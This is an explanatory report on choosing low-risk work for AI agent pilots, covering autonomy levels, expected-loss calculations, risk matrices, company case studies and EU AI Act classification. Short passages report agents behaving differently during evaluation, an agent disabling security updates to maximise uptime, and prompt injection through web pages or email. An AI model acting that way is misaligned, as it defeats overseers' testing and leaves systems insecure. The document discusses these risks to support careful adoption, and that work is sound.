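# Choosing low-risk domains for AI agent pilots and designing human review around them

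## What is an agent pilot, and why start with low-risk work?

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using software tools. An agent pilot is a time-limited trial of an agent on an organisation's real work, with a restricted scope and a decision at the end on whether to expand, change or stop. Governments and security agencies widely advise organisations to run their first pilots in a domain (an area of work, such as internal IT support or prescription renewal) where mistakes do little harm, and to make sure people can check and correct the agent.

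The advice is to start with low-risk work because agents take actions instead of only producing text. If a chatbot drafts a wrong reply to a customer, the person who reads it can throw it away. An agent with the right permissions can send the reply, change the customer's record and issue a refund before anyone looks. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* draws the same contrast between generative AI, which describes what to do, and agentic AI, which tries to do it.

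### What an agent consists of

Researchers and regulators have not agreed on a definition of an AI agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), instead describes features that agents usually share, namely some independent planning, decision-making and action over multiple steps towards a user-defined goal. The framework focuses on agents built around a generative AI model, although software agents that follow fixed rules have existed for much longer.

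An agent has four main parts. The model, usually a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to interpret and produce language), interprets the request and plans a series of steps. The instructions set out the agent's role and limits in ordinary language. Memory holds information from earlier interactions or outside sources. Tools let the model use other software, for instance to search the web, write to a database or make a payment. An agent that schedules meetings might have instructions never to book before nine, a memory of which room the team prefers, and tools for reading calendars and sending invitations, without which it could only suggest a time.

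IMDA also lists controls and logs as normal components of an agent. Controls include access restrictions and requirements for human approval, and logs record what the agent did. Much of designing a pilot is making choices about these two components.

### Action space and autonomy

An agent's action space is separate from its autonomy. The action space is everything the agent can technically do, given its tools and its permissions on them. Autonomy is how far the agent decides what to do next without a person's approval. IMDA illustrates the difference with a software-engineering agent in four configurations.

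| | Smaller action space | Larger action space |
|---|---|---|
| **Less autonomy** | Sees lists of files but needs approval to read a particular one; cannot write to files or use the web | Browses the web and reads and modifies files, but only with approval at each step, according to a fixed procedure, or both |
| **More autonomy** | Searches and reads any file to diagnose faults; cannot write to files or reach external systems | Browses the web, writes code, runs tests and releases new features and fixes on its own |

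A read-only diagnostic agent can run unattended all night without damaging a file because it lacks permission to change one, though it could still read something confidential. An agent that modifies files under step-by-step approval can do real damage, and the safeguard is the person who reviews each proposal. Unlike a missing permission, this safeguard depends on the reviewer's attention. Computer-use agents, which operate a screen, mouse and keyboard as a person would, are especially hard to confine by limiting their tools, because their one main tool can reach almost anything a person could reach from the same machine.

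Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) make a similar distinction in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, using "agency" for roughly what IMDA calls action space. For example, an agent that can use only a calculator but runs continuously in the background has low agency and high autonomy. An agent that has many tools but stops to ask for feedback has high agency and low autonomy. They argue from this that autonomy is a design decision. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, and can leave a weaker one alone with a simple, well-scoped task. An organisation planning a pilot therefore does not have to loosen supervision when it uses a stronger model.

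### In, on and out of the loop

Three terms describe a person's role in overseeing an agent. With a human in the loop, a person must approve or decide before an action takes effect. With a human on the loop, the agent acts while a person monitors it and can intervene. With the human out of the loop, the agent acts and no one is monitoring it closely enough to intervene in time.

The Government of Canada explains four levels of autonomy using the example of scheduling a meeting, which also illustrates the three phrases. At level 1 ("assistive"), the software suggests available times, and a person picks one and sends the invitations. At level 2 ("semi-autonomous"), the system proposes a time and drafts an invitation for a person to approve. Both levels keep a human in the loop, but at level 2 the person only checks the system's choice. At level 3 ("high autonomy"), the user gives one instruction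 to set up a meeting with three named colleagues next week. The system books it under delegated permissions, logs its actions and notifies the user. The human is now on the loop, provided the user reads the notice and can still cancel. At level 4 ("adaptive autonomy"), the system keeps monitoring the participants' availability, proposes or makes changes within set constraints, and passes exceptions to a person, which is called escalation.

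None of these levels is designed to leave the human out of the loop, but neglect can have that effect. If nobody opens the notifications at level 3, the scheduler runs unsupervised. Phrases like "in the loop" and "on the loop" also fit single actions better than whole systems. A level 4 scheduler may have a human on the loop for routine changes and in the loop for exceptions.

Feng and colleagues name their five levels after the role of the user:

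- As an operator, the user directs the work and the agent helps on request.
- As a collaborator, the user shares the planning and the tasks with the agent and can take over at any time.
- As a consultant, the user gives preferences and feedback while the agent leads.
- As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle or needs consent for a consequential action.
- As an observer, the user can read activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other control.

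They warn that approvers who disengage may start rubber-stamping, a form of automation bias (the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking). They also warn that a lower level of autonomy can be falsely reassuring. They argue that an agent that can earn its own revenue after one simple approval poses similar risks to one that needs no approval.

Scales of this kind are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) gives a short history that starts with Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for the remote control of underwater machines and includes the levels of driving automation for cars. Most AI agents fall short of full autonomy, the top of the scale, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks.

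### How a pilot differs from a test and from deployment

In a laboratory test, the agent works in a controlled setting where its mistakes have little or no outside effect. Google and three Singapore government bodies, including IMDA, set up a sandbox (an isolated test environment) for computer-use agents. One possible use was helping citizens apply for social assistance, and the testers checked whether the agent would leave out personal details that an application did not need. IMDA reports that the agent included them in a significant number of cases, sometimes because it treated all the information it had received as required. Such an error in a sandbox calls for better instructions, but in live use it could disclose a person's private information to an official who did not need it.

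However, testing has limits. IMDA advises organisations to make the test environment as close to the real one as possible, but to weigh that realism against the risk of giving an agent access too early to tools that affect the real world. It also doesn't expect anyone to foresee every outcome, because agents respond to changing conditions.

In a pilot, the agent works in production, on the live systems the organisation depends on, and real people receive the results. The pilot has an end date and a limited scope, and its purpose is to learn more about the agent before deciding whether to keep it. In full deployment, the organisation has already made that decision, and the agent has a much wider scope and no end date. Shadow running comes between testing and a pilot. The agent makes decisions on real cases, but staff do not carry out the agent's decisions and only compare them with human ones.

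The Government Technology Agency of Singapore (GovTech) followed much of this sequence with coding agents. It first tested for common failures and attacks, such as hallucination (plausible but false output) and manipulation of the agent. In October 2025 it released two coding assistants, Windsurf and the agent mode of GitHub Copilot, to its own employees only. They could use the assistants on systems that were not critical infrastructure and had lower levels of data access, but could not connect them to external tool servers. Meanwhile, GovTech built central logging and tested a controlled route to approved servers. By mid-2026 it was beginning to extend access to developers in other government agencies, with outside contractors to follow. It had also found constant approval requests burdensome, and let users opt for sandboxes in which the agent could run some commands without asking. The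 scope was that of a pilot, but IMDA mentions no fixed date for deciding whether to stop, so GovTech's own term, "phased rollout", fits better.

### What "low-risk" refers to

Risk here means downstream risk, the likelihood and severity of harm from an agent's action, including harm to people and systems outside the pilot. IMDA likewise treats risk as a function of probability and impact. The simplest such function multiplies the two, so an error rate alone is a poor guide to risk because it leaves out impact.

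Suppose a scheduling agent gets one booking in 20 wrong, and each wrong booking wastes £5 of somebody's time. The expected harm is 0.05 × £5, or 25 pence per booking. If a payments agent makes one error in 1,000 payments, and each error loses £20,000, its expected harm is 0.001 × £20,000, or £20 per payment. The payments agent's expected harm per action is 80 times as high, even though it makes errors 50 times less often.

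An organisation can absorb a steady trickle of wrong bookings, but a single lost payment may ruin a small firm, and a leaked medical record cannot be made private again. Reversibility, meaning whether people can undo an action fully, quickly and at low cost, therefore counts heavily in judgements of severity, along with factors such as access to sensitive data.

### The six agencies' advice

*Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* makes the most prominent case for starting with low-risk work. Six cyber security agencies in five countries issued this joint guidance on 1 May 2026: the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre, the United States' Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and National Security Agency, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and the National Cyber Security Centres of New Zealand (NCSC-NZ) and the United Kingdom. NCSC-NZ (2026)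 and the Australian Signals Directorate each published it under that title.

The agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Organisations should begin with clearly defined tasks, add access and autonomy in phases, keep evaluating the agent, and withdraw both when it fails. Until practice matures, they should put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". The agencies also suggest considering alternatives to agents, since abolishing a low-value process may carry less risk than automating it.

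Their reason is largely that agents are hard to test. The agencies write that many methods for evaluating agent security are still evolving, and that results may be sensitive to minor changes in wording, vary by scenario and only partly reflect real conditions. They judge that these gaps make reliable validation nearly impossible. Agents based on language models may also behave differently during an evaluation, so a good result may not carry over to daily use. An agent can also meet the letter of its goal in a way that nobody wanted. In the agencies' example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates to avoid restarts.

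Risk depends on how likely a harmful action is and how severe it would be. An organisation would estimate the likelihood by testing the agent. If testing is too weak to give a reliable estimate, the organisation can still limit severity to some extent by choosing work in which even a bad error does little damage and staff can correct it.

This argument is sound, but it rests on expert judgement and constructed scenarios. The agencies do not compare failure rates between organisations that started small and those that did not. A pilot on easy work also shares a weakness of the tests it supplements, because good results in booking meetings are poor evidence about paying suppliers. Expanding in phases partly addresses this, since organisations then have to gather separate evidence for each new kind of work. The agencies also observe that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure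 and defence, so practice has already moved ahead of the advice.

Other official bodies give compatible advice. The Government of Canada tells its departments to explore decision support and low-risk internal workflows before higher-impact uses, and IMDA suggests lower-risk internal systems as one way to start a gradual rollout. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends tightly bounded pilots and considers an agent unready if the organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions. British and Canadian agencies also helped write the joint guidance, so the agreement is not wholly independent.

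The six agencies ask organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and insist that designers or operators, never the agent, decide when an action needs human approval. They do not list low-risk domains. An organisation that accepts this guidance still has to decide where to let an agent act and how to keep people able to correct it.

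## What makes a domain low-risk, and how are candidates ranked?

A domain is low-risk when an agent's errors would do little damage and staff could correct them before the damage spread. To help organisations assess particular work, IMDA lists factors that raise the impact of a failure, its likelihood, or both, and gives a safer and a riskier example of each.

| Factor | Raises | Safer example | Riskier example |
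|---|---|---|---|
| Low tolerance of error | Impact | Summarising internal meetings | Making financial transactions |
| Access to sensitive data | Impact | Agent sees only public information | Agent needs customers' personal data |
| Access to external systems | Impact and likelihood | Agent uses internal tools and a knowledge base that trusted staff maintain | Agent sends data to other companies' software or reads the open web |
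| Scope of actions | Impact | Agent can only read a database, or has a few set tools | Agent can change the database, or operate any screen |
| Irreversibility | Impact | Scheduling meetings | Emailing people outside the organisation |
| Autonomy | Likelihood | Agent follows a written procedure | Agent chooses every step |
| Task complexity | Likelihood | Extracting action points from a transcript | Applying a nuanced data-sharing policy to outside requests |
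| Outside provider | Likelihood | In-house team builds and maintains the agent | Vendor discloses little about how the agent works |
| System complexity | Likelihood | One agent works through a fixed sequence | Several agents decide together and hand work to each other |

Whether an action is reversible depends on its consequences as well as on whether the software can undo it. Staff can delete a mistaken order from a database in seconds, but if the order created a contract, the organisation may still owe the money. Sensitive data is riskier when the agent has persistent memory, because the agent can carry personal details from one session into the next.

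External systems make failure more likely, partly because they expose the agent to attackers. An agent that reads web pages or incoming email may encounter a prompt injection, text planted to make the model follow an attacker's instructions. Even a meeting scheduler is vulnerable if it reads invitations from strangers. IMDA recommends threat modelling, in which staff write out the steps an attacker might take, and taint tracing, in which they map how untrusted data could move through the system.

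IMDA calls its list non-exhaustive and gives no weights or cut-offs. An organisation can use the list to identify what could go wrong with one candidate, but it needs another method to compare several.

### Assess the action, not the department

"Customer service" is too broad to have a single level of risk. An agent that tells a customer when a parcel will arrive reads one record, and a wrong answer probably leads to a second phone call. An agent that issues refunds moves money out of the company. Giving the whole department one rating would either let in refunds as low-risk or exclude delivery questions as high-risk.

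It is safer to list actions, each with its object and limit, such as "look up a delivery date", "change a delivery address" and "refund up to $50". The list can also reveal risks that are hard to see from a department's name. For example, changing an address sounds clerical, but a fraudster could use it to redirect someone else's goods.

A high-stakes department can also contain a limited task. Bank of Singapore, the private banking arm of OCBC, uses agents to draft memos on the sources of its clients' wealth. According to IMDA, the agents extract information, write and check the drafts, and start only when a predefined workflow triggers them. They make no credit or risk decisions, and staff validate what they produce. This narrow authority limits what the agents can do wrong. But they handle private financial documents, so the work would not meet the six cyber security agencies' requirement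 that tasks be "non-sensitive".

Departments are also a poor unit to assess in government, as *Making Agentic AI Work for Government* (2026), a World Economic Forum report written with the consultancy Capgemini, argues. The report instead assesses "functions", which are recurring activities that cut across ministries, such as assessing eligibility for a benefit. Functions are a better unit, but each still includes several actions. Assessing eligibility involves gathering information, which is fairly harmless, but also deciding who receives money. The report acknowledges that a function with a poor overall score may contain smaller processes that suit an agent.

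### A formula for expected loss

Once an organisation has a list of actions, it can estimate what each would cost in errors over the whole pilot:

**expected loss = number of actions × chance of a harmful error × cost if the error stands × (1 − chance that someone catches and undoes it in time)**

If an agent reschedules 1,000 appointments and gets 3% of them wrong, it makes 30 errors. If customers or staff catch and fix 90% of these, three remain uncorrected. At $20 each, the expected loss is $60.

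Now suppose another agent makes 50 supplier payments with an error rate of 0.5%. The company loses $20,000 on each error that stands, and staff reverse half of the errors in time. The expected loss is 50 × 0.005 × $20,000 × 0.5, or $2,500, which is about 42 times the $60 expected loss from rescheduling. Staff would have to reverse almost 99% of the wrong payments to bring the expected loss down to $60.

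In this formula, how long staff have to correct an error "in time" depends on the domain. They can usually correct a wrong appointment until it takes place, but a wrong payment may be unrecoverable once the recipient moves the money. The formula also assigns no cost to corrected errors. If each of the 27 corrected appointments takes $4 of a clerk's time, the corrections cost $108, more than the errors that weren't corrected in time.

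The payments pilot's expected loss of $2,500 is an average, but the pilot happens only once. If errors are independent, it has about an 88% chance of losing nothing and a 12% chance of losing at least $20,000, which could ruin a small firm. The estimate of $20,000 may also be too low, since a misplaced decimal point could turn a $20,000 payment into one of $200,000.

An organisation therefore needs to decide the largest single loss it would accept and reject any action that could cause a larger one, even if the average loss is low. It also needs a limit on total losses, because an agent can repeat the same error. For example, an agent that confuses the day and the month could misbook hundreds of appointments in an afternoon. Permissions and spending caps can enforce both limits. Some harms, such as an unfair refusal of help, have no sensible monetary value, so the organisation has to deal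 with them outside the formula.

### How errors add up over a long task

In the formula, the chance of a harmful error refers to the whole action, which may take an agent many steps. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and the steps are independent, the chance that all 20 steps succeed is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. At 95% per step, it falls to about 36%. Shortening the task to five steps at 99% each raises it to about 95%.

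Real agents may succeed more often than this calculation suggests, because they may notice that a step has failed and try again, and ordinary software may reject an impossible date. Errors also tend to cluster in hard cases. In the extreme, an agent could get every step wrong on 1% of tasks and every step right on the rest. Its success rate would then be 99% both per step and per task.

An early error can also grow in later steps. In IMDA's supply-chain example, an agent invents a stock figure, and later steps reorder far too much or too little because of it. The 82% figure counts such a run as one failure, however far off the order is. The calculation is a useful warning about long tasks, but an organisation that wants an error rate for the formula should measure it on complete tasks.

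### How Dayos sorted its IT tickets

Dayos, a Singapore company that sells business automation software, used a simpler method to decide what its own agent could do. It replaced its internal ServiceNow IT ticketing system with an agent built on its product Hero. The agent reads every IT request from staff, judges its urgency and complexity, and either resolves it or passes it to a person. IMDA publishes the company's account as a case study.

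Before the agent went live, Dayos scored each type of ticket on three questions:

- How bad would it be if the agent got this wrong?
- Can someone undo the action?
- Is it realistic for a person to review each step?

The scores put each type of ticket into one of three tiers. Tier 1 covers 60% of tickets, including password resets, access requests and status questions. Dayos considers these low in severity and fully reversible. The agent proposes a solution, the employee who raised the ticket confirms it or objects, and the agent adjusts until the ticket closes. No engineer takes part, but the agent records its reasoning and a confidence score for each action, and a reviewer audits a sample biweekly.

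Tier 2 covers 30% of tickets, such as repairing a faulty connection between two systems or updating the list of accounts in the company's ledger. These tickets are moderately severe and partly reversible. The agent checks logs, queries the connected systems, reports the probable cause and proposes a fix. A qualified engineer must approve the fix before it takes effect.

Tier 3 covers the remaining 10%, which includes changes to security and permissions and releases of new software onto live systems. The agent does not touch these tickets. Dayos says it may reconsider some of them when safeguards improve.

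None of the three questions is about how likely the agent is to fail. This is sensible for a first screening, since a company knows little about an agent's error rate before using it. Dayos can judge from experience how bad a wrong change to the ledger would be, and whether an engineer has time to check it.

Dayos reports that it retired the old system in 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. These are the company's own figures about a product it sells, and the case study gives no error rates or audit results. Some of the tier assignments are also questionable. Access requests are in Tier 1 as fully reversible, but if the agent mistakenly gives an employee access to a confidential folder, withdrawing the access doesn't undo what the employee has already read. The employee can reliably confirm that a new password works, but their confirmation is a poor check on whether they should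 have had access at all. The agent could also mistake a permissions change for a routine request, and the change could then go through without the engineer's review.

### Scoring many candidates at once

MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, assigns agents to five levels of agency. According to IMDA, the levels reflect an agent's actions and permissions, the human oversight it receives and the data it can reach. Lower-level agents go through a quick approval process, mid-level agents need an AI impact assessment, and higher-level agents need a review of how they fit into the company's systems, with testing where appropriate. MSD is also installing software that enforces its policies while agents run, and will not enable the higher levels of autonomy until this is in place. By default, it confines agents built into a vendor's product to that vendor's system.

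Dayos decides how much freedom an agent should have based on its task, while MSD uses the agent's freedom to decide how much scrutiny it needs. MSD's approach directs reviewers' time to the agents with the most freedom, but it cannot replace assessing the task, because even an agent with little freedom can put a serious mistake into a clinical document.

The World Economic Forum's report compares 70 government functions, which its experts scored from 1 to 4 on nine criteria. Three criteria measure potential: whether software can do the work, whether the work needs an agent rather than simpler automation, and whether it is frequent or important enough to justify the investment. Another three measure the difficulty of implementation: data quality, technical integration and staff resistance. The last three measure risk: privacy, ethical threats and the consequences of errors.

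The report averages each group of three, then averages difficulty and risk to get "complexity". Readiness is potential minus complexity. Ten functions score above 1.5 and count as high-readiness, 25 score from 1.0 to 1.5 and count as medium, and the other 35 count as low.

Readiness in this sense differs from low risk. Cybersecurity monitoring ties for the highest readiness score, about 2.17 (4.00 − (1.00 + 2.67) ÷ 2), although its risk score is 2.67 out of 4. Monitoring the quality of public services has the lowest possible risk score, 1.00, but ranks 35th because its potential is lower and its data and systems are harder to work with. The report acknowledges the difference and warns against treating any of its top four functions as low-stakes.

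The weights explain this. The consequences of errors make up a third of the risk score, which makes up half of complexity, so an extra point for consequences lowers readiness by one sixth of a point. An extra point for volume raises readiness by one third of a point, enough to cancel out two extra points for the severity of errors. This weighting is a poor way to choose a first pilot, though it may suit a government planning years of investment, with time to build safeguards for each function. For example, preparing and awarding public tenders ranks sixth, even though IMDA cites biased vendor selection as an example of the harm agents can do.

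### What is wrong with risk scores

Risk analysts have criticised scoring methods like this for years, especially the risk matrix, a grid that combines frequency and severity ratings into a priority level, often shown in traffic-light colours. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, analysed these grids mathematically and found that typical ones can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%.

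Suppose, for example, that an organisation uses a matrix of error rate and cost. It rates an error rate below 1% as low, from 1% to 10% as medium and above 10% as high. It rates a cost below $100 as low, from $100 to $10,000 as medium and above $10,000 as high.

| Action | Error rate | Cost of an error | Ratings | Expected loss per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.1% | $110 | Medium, medium | $1.21 |
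| B | 9% | $9,000 | Medium, medium | $810 |
| C | 0.9% | $9,500 | Low, medium | $85.50 |

A and B fall in the same cell, although B loses nearly 670 times as much per action. Cox calls this range compression. C's error rate is just below a boundary, so C gets a lower rating than A even though its expected loss is about 70 times as high.

Cox found that the problem is worst when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that more frequent hazards tend to be less severe. Decisions based on a matrix can then be worse than random. Candidates for an agent pilot may well show this pattern, with frequent cheap errors in bookings and rare expensive ones in payments.

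The ratings are also subjective, and Cox notes that two users can give opposite ratings to the same risk. eight2late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) is a blog post that summarises this research. It cites an analysis by Hubbard in which 75% of responses on a five-point scale were a 3 or a 4. If most candidates receive one of two scores, small differences of opinion decide the ranking. The post also cites work by Budescu, Broomell and Po, who found that people understood verbal descriptions of probability very differently even when they had specific guidelines.

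Adding or averaging ratings also assumes that they are evenly spaced, as the World Economic Forum states about its own method. A rating of 4 means more than a rating of 2, but not necessarily twice as much. Even spacing makes the step from a trivial error to a minor one count the same as the step from a serious error to a catastrophic one.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) criticises matrices but acknowledges that they remain popular because they are simple and need little data. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, who tested Cox's concern on a public-health case, grant that a matrix can help people discuss which risks are high and which are low. Another response is to base the ratings on probabilities. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) does this for weather warnings, using probabilistic forecasts so that the warnings can be evaluated consistently.

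A team planning a pilot has no such forecasts, and its inputs to the expected-loss formula may be guesses too. But the pilot can prove a guess like "a 3% error rate" wrong, which it mostly can't do for "medium likelihood". Cox advises using matrices with caution and explaining the judgements built into them. For a pilot, that makes them suitable for starting a discussion but not for making the final choice.

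### Exclude first, then rank

A total score lets a strength in one area make up for a weakness in another. That is reasonable if the weakness is an awkward database, but dangerous if it is a loss the organisation cannot bear. Exclusion criteria avoid this problem because a candidate that fails any one of them is rejected, however well it scores elsewhere. The six agencies' restriction to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and Dayos's third tier both work this way.

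Suppose a boiler servicing company is considering four actions for its first agent. It scores each from 1 to 4 for value, ease of implementation and safety. It also requires that no single error cost more than $1,000 and that staff be able to undo any error within a working day.

| Candidate | Value | Ease | Safety | Total | Worst single loss | Staff can undo it within a day? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
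| Pay suppliers | 4 | 4 | 1 | 9 | $20,000 or more | No |
| Reschedule appointments | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 | $200 | Yes |
| Summarise internal meetings | 1 | 3 | 4 | 8 | $100 | Yes |
| Delete dormant customer accounts | 2 | 4 | 1 | 7 | $500 | No |

Paying suppliers has the highest total score, but the exclusion criteria rule it out. They rule out deleting accounts too, which meets the cost limit but fails on reversibility. A real list of criteria would also cover access to sensitive data and uses that the law treats as high-risk.

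The company can compare the two remaining candidates in dollars. Suppose rescheduling 1,000 appointments saves three minutes each at $30 an hour, or $1,500. Subtracting the $60 expected loss and the $108 spent on corrections leaves $1,332. Summarising 40 meetings saves 15 minutes each, or $300, and loses perhaps $4 to errors, which leaves about $296. The two candidates had the same total score, but rescheduling is worth about four and a half times as much, before the cost of building and running either agent.

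Excluding the payments could cost the company money. If prompt payment earned a 1% discount on 50 invoices of $20,000, the agent would bring in $10,000 against an expected loss of $2,500, making payments by far the most profitable candidate. But the $2,500 estimate depends on an error rate and a catch rate that the company has not yet measured. If the true error rate were 5% and staff caught only 20% of errors, the expected loss would be $40,000.

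The estimates for rescheduling could be just as wrong. With a 30% error rate and the same 20% catch rate, the loss would be $4,800 if nobody stopped the agent. But if the 1,000 appointments were spread over 20 working days, the agent would make about 15 errors a day, and the company would probably notice within the first day or two. The payments agent would make two or three errors in the whole month, and the company might hear of them only when an unpaid supplier complained. When errors are frequent and each one costs little, an organisation has a chance to correct its estimates before it has lost much.

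The company could also change the payments task so that it passes. An agent could match invoices to orders and prepare each payment for an employee to release, much as Dayos's engineers approve fixes in the second tier. The agent could not then move money itself, although a careless employee could still release a wrong payment.

### Whether safe pilots are worth running

Critics of this approach argue that it selects work of little value. Dave Erickson of Elastic, a search and monitoring software company, told the government technology outlet MeriTalk that US federal agencies used to choose AI projects mainly by risk. He thinks the technology is now mature enough for them to look more at how much tedious work an agent removes compared with the cost of building and maintaining it. He has a commercial interest in wider adoption, but cost is a real concern. The World Economic Forum cites a projection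 by the research firm Gartner that organisations will cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls.

Low-risk work can still be valuable if there is enough of it. The German Federal Employment Agency piloted an agent that turns written requests for software changes into structured tickets for developers. The World Economic Forum estimates that the agent could save the team around 150 hours a month, assuming about 20 tickets a day at 20 minutes each. This is a projection, not a measured saving, but it shows that routine work can take up much of skilled people's time. Erickson describes the aim as high value and low risk.

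The objection that an easy pilot teaches little about difficult work is harder to answer. The OECD's *Implementation challenges that hinder the strategic use of AI in government* reports that most AI uses governments have implemented have not spread beyond their original setting. It adds that wider use is not always the goal, and that a use that suits one government function is often inappropriate for another. The finding covers AI in general, so it cannot show whether low-risk agent pilots spread less than others.

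Some lessons from low-risk pilots do carry over to riskier work. Ommundsen argues in *Where should governments start with agentic AI?* that early successes give institutions the confidence to take on harder problems. Confidence alone is a doubtful benefit, since an easy success can make people trust an agent with work it has never done. Practical experience is more useful, because even a low-stakes pilot forces an organisation to decide who is accountable, how staff report errors and who may switch the agent off. Riskier work will need the same arrangements.

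An organisation can also choose a safe task that resembles the harder one. For the boiler company, an agent that reschedules appointments might use the same customer database and staff as a later agent for refunds, while one that summarises meetings would share little with it. The World Economic Forum warns that a pilot on cleaned-up data in a controlled setting will not reveal the difficulties of live use. It recommends using real workflows, data and users, with limits on what can go wrong. A low-risk pilot should therefore limit the consequences of errors but keep ordinary conditions, including badly written requests and missing records.

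### When an ordinary program is the better choice

Many of the features that make a task low-risk also make an agent unnecessary. If a task is short and has a written procedure and few possible actions, a program that follows fixed rules can often do it. IMDA notes that such programs suit some uses better than agents do. A password reset, for instance, may need only a web page that checks the employee's identity and issues a new password. The page can have faults, but it will not misinterpret a request or add steps that aren't in the procedure.

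Dropping the task may be even safer, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out. The World Economic Forum recommends that an organisation first eliminate unnecessary work, then standardise and optimise what remains, and only then automate it. If nobody reads the summaries of the boiler company's meetings, the company would save more time by no longer producing them than by having an agent write them.

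An agent is most useful in a pilot when the requests vary but the permitted actions are few and easy to undo. For example, a customer who wants to move an appointment may write that "Tuesday is no good now, my son's off school", or reply to an old email with a new date. A fixed program would struggle with such messages, but a language model can usually interpret them. The model can then pass the request to an ordinary program, without needing control of the calendar itself. That program offers only free slots, refuses impossible dates and keeps the old booking until the customer confirms the new one. According to IMDA, most agents in businesses are already hybrids that combine fixed rules with some autonomy.

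## Which uses does the law treat as too consequential for a light-touch pilot?

The expected-loss formula mostly measures harm to the organisation that runs the agent, whereas the law also protects the people the agent's decisions affect. For example, the European Union's AI Act lists using an agent to sort job applications as high-risk. The task looks low-risk to the employer because no money changes hands, staff can re-sort the list in seconds, and the rejected candidate bears most of the loss. The employer will probably never learn which good candidate it missed. The Act does not list paying suppliers, although that task failed the boiler company's exclusion criteria.

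An organisation therefore has to check a task's legal category separately from its own risk rating. The AI Act and Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making show two ways the law identifies high-consequence uses. The Act covers companies as well as public bodies, while the directive binds about 97 federal institutions. Organisations also have other laws to check, such as EU data protection law, which remains in force alongside the AI Act, and national rules in other countries.

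### The European Union's high-risk list

Under Article 6 of the EU AI Act, an AI system can be classed as high-risk if it is part of a product that must pass an independent safety assessment, or if its use is listed in Annex III. The second route matters more for office work.

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only certain uses within each area are high-risk. In employment, they include selecting candidates, deciding on promotion or dismissal, and monitoring workers' performance. In public benefits, they include assessing eligibility and granting, reducing or reclaiming payments.

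Annex III can also cover internal work, because it includes allocating tasks on the basis of individual behaviour or personal traits. An agent that assigns IT tickets to whichever engineer is free is probably not covered, but one that assigns them based on how each engineer behaves could be.

The Act permits high-risk systems but requires their providers (the organisations that develop them or have them developed) to manage risks, ensure accuracy and allow for human oversight. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the AI Omnibus, a set of amendments to the Act, postpones them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products. A pilot in early 2027 would finish before then, but expanding it could commit the organisation to a system that soon has to comply.

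Most of the detail on how to apply Annex III comes from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard says national authorities are likely to follow the guidelines. Details may change before the Commission adopts a final version, which it plans to do by the end of 2026, according to the compliance vendor Secure Privacy.

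### Adding a reviewer does not change the category

Under the draft guidelines, a system's intended purpose determines whether it is on the list. Having a person approve each output does not change that purpose. Human oversight is a requirement for high-risk systems, so adding it does not remove a system from that category.

Human review can make an agent safer in practice without changing its legal classification. Dayos made its second tier of IT tickets safe enough for an agent by requiring an engineer to approve each fix. An employer could also make an agent that scores candidates safer by having a recruiter check the scores, but the law would still classify the agent as high-risk.

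Human involvement can still help a provider show that the agent's task is minor. Article 6(3) exempts a system listed in Annex III if it meets any one of four conditions, and the Commission gives examples of what does and does not qualify.

| Exception | Qualifies | Does not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents in a visa file as "useful" or "less useful" |
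| Improving completed human work | Polishing the wording of a manager's finished promotion report | Checking a person's decision and proposing a substantially different one |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Auditing anonymised hiring records for inconsistencies | Inferring criteria from past decisions and proposing a new assessment |
| Preparatory task | Giving a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions | Answering the officer's legal questions about one applicant's eligibility |

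The European Commission interprets all four conditions narrowly because an exempt system must not materially influence the outcome of a decision. Providers decide whether an exception applies, but they must document their reasoning before launch and register the system in an EU database. A national authority can reject the provider's assessment and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

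No exception applies if the system profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work, health, reliability or behaviour. Predicting from a CV how well someone would do a job is profiling, but grouping people by age may not be. The rule covers staff as well as applicants, so a tool that looks for inconsistencies in hiring decisions might qualify for the third exception but would lose it if it also evaluated the recruiters' personal characteristics.

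### The law can put an agent's actions back together

Assessing each action separately helps an organisation find the risky parts of a job, but the AI Act may treat several harmless-looking actions as one high-risk system.

Suppose a developer divides recruitment among three agents: one extracts qualifications from CVs, one compares them with the job description, and one books interviews with the best matches. Extraction and booking might each count as a narrow procedural task on their own. But under the draft guidelines, the three agents form a single high-risk system because together they influence who gets an interview. A function can keep its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and its output does not materially influence how anyone examines an individual case.

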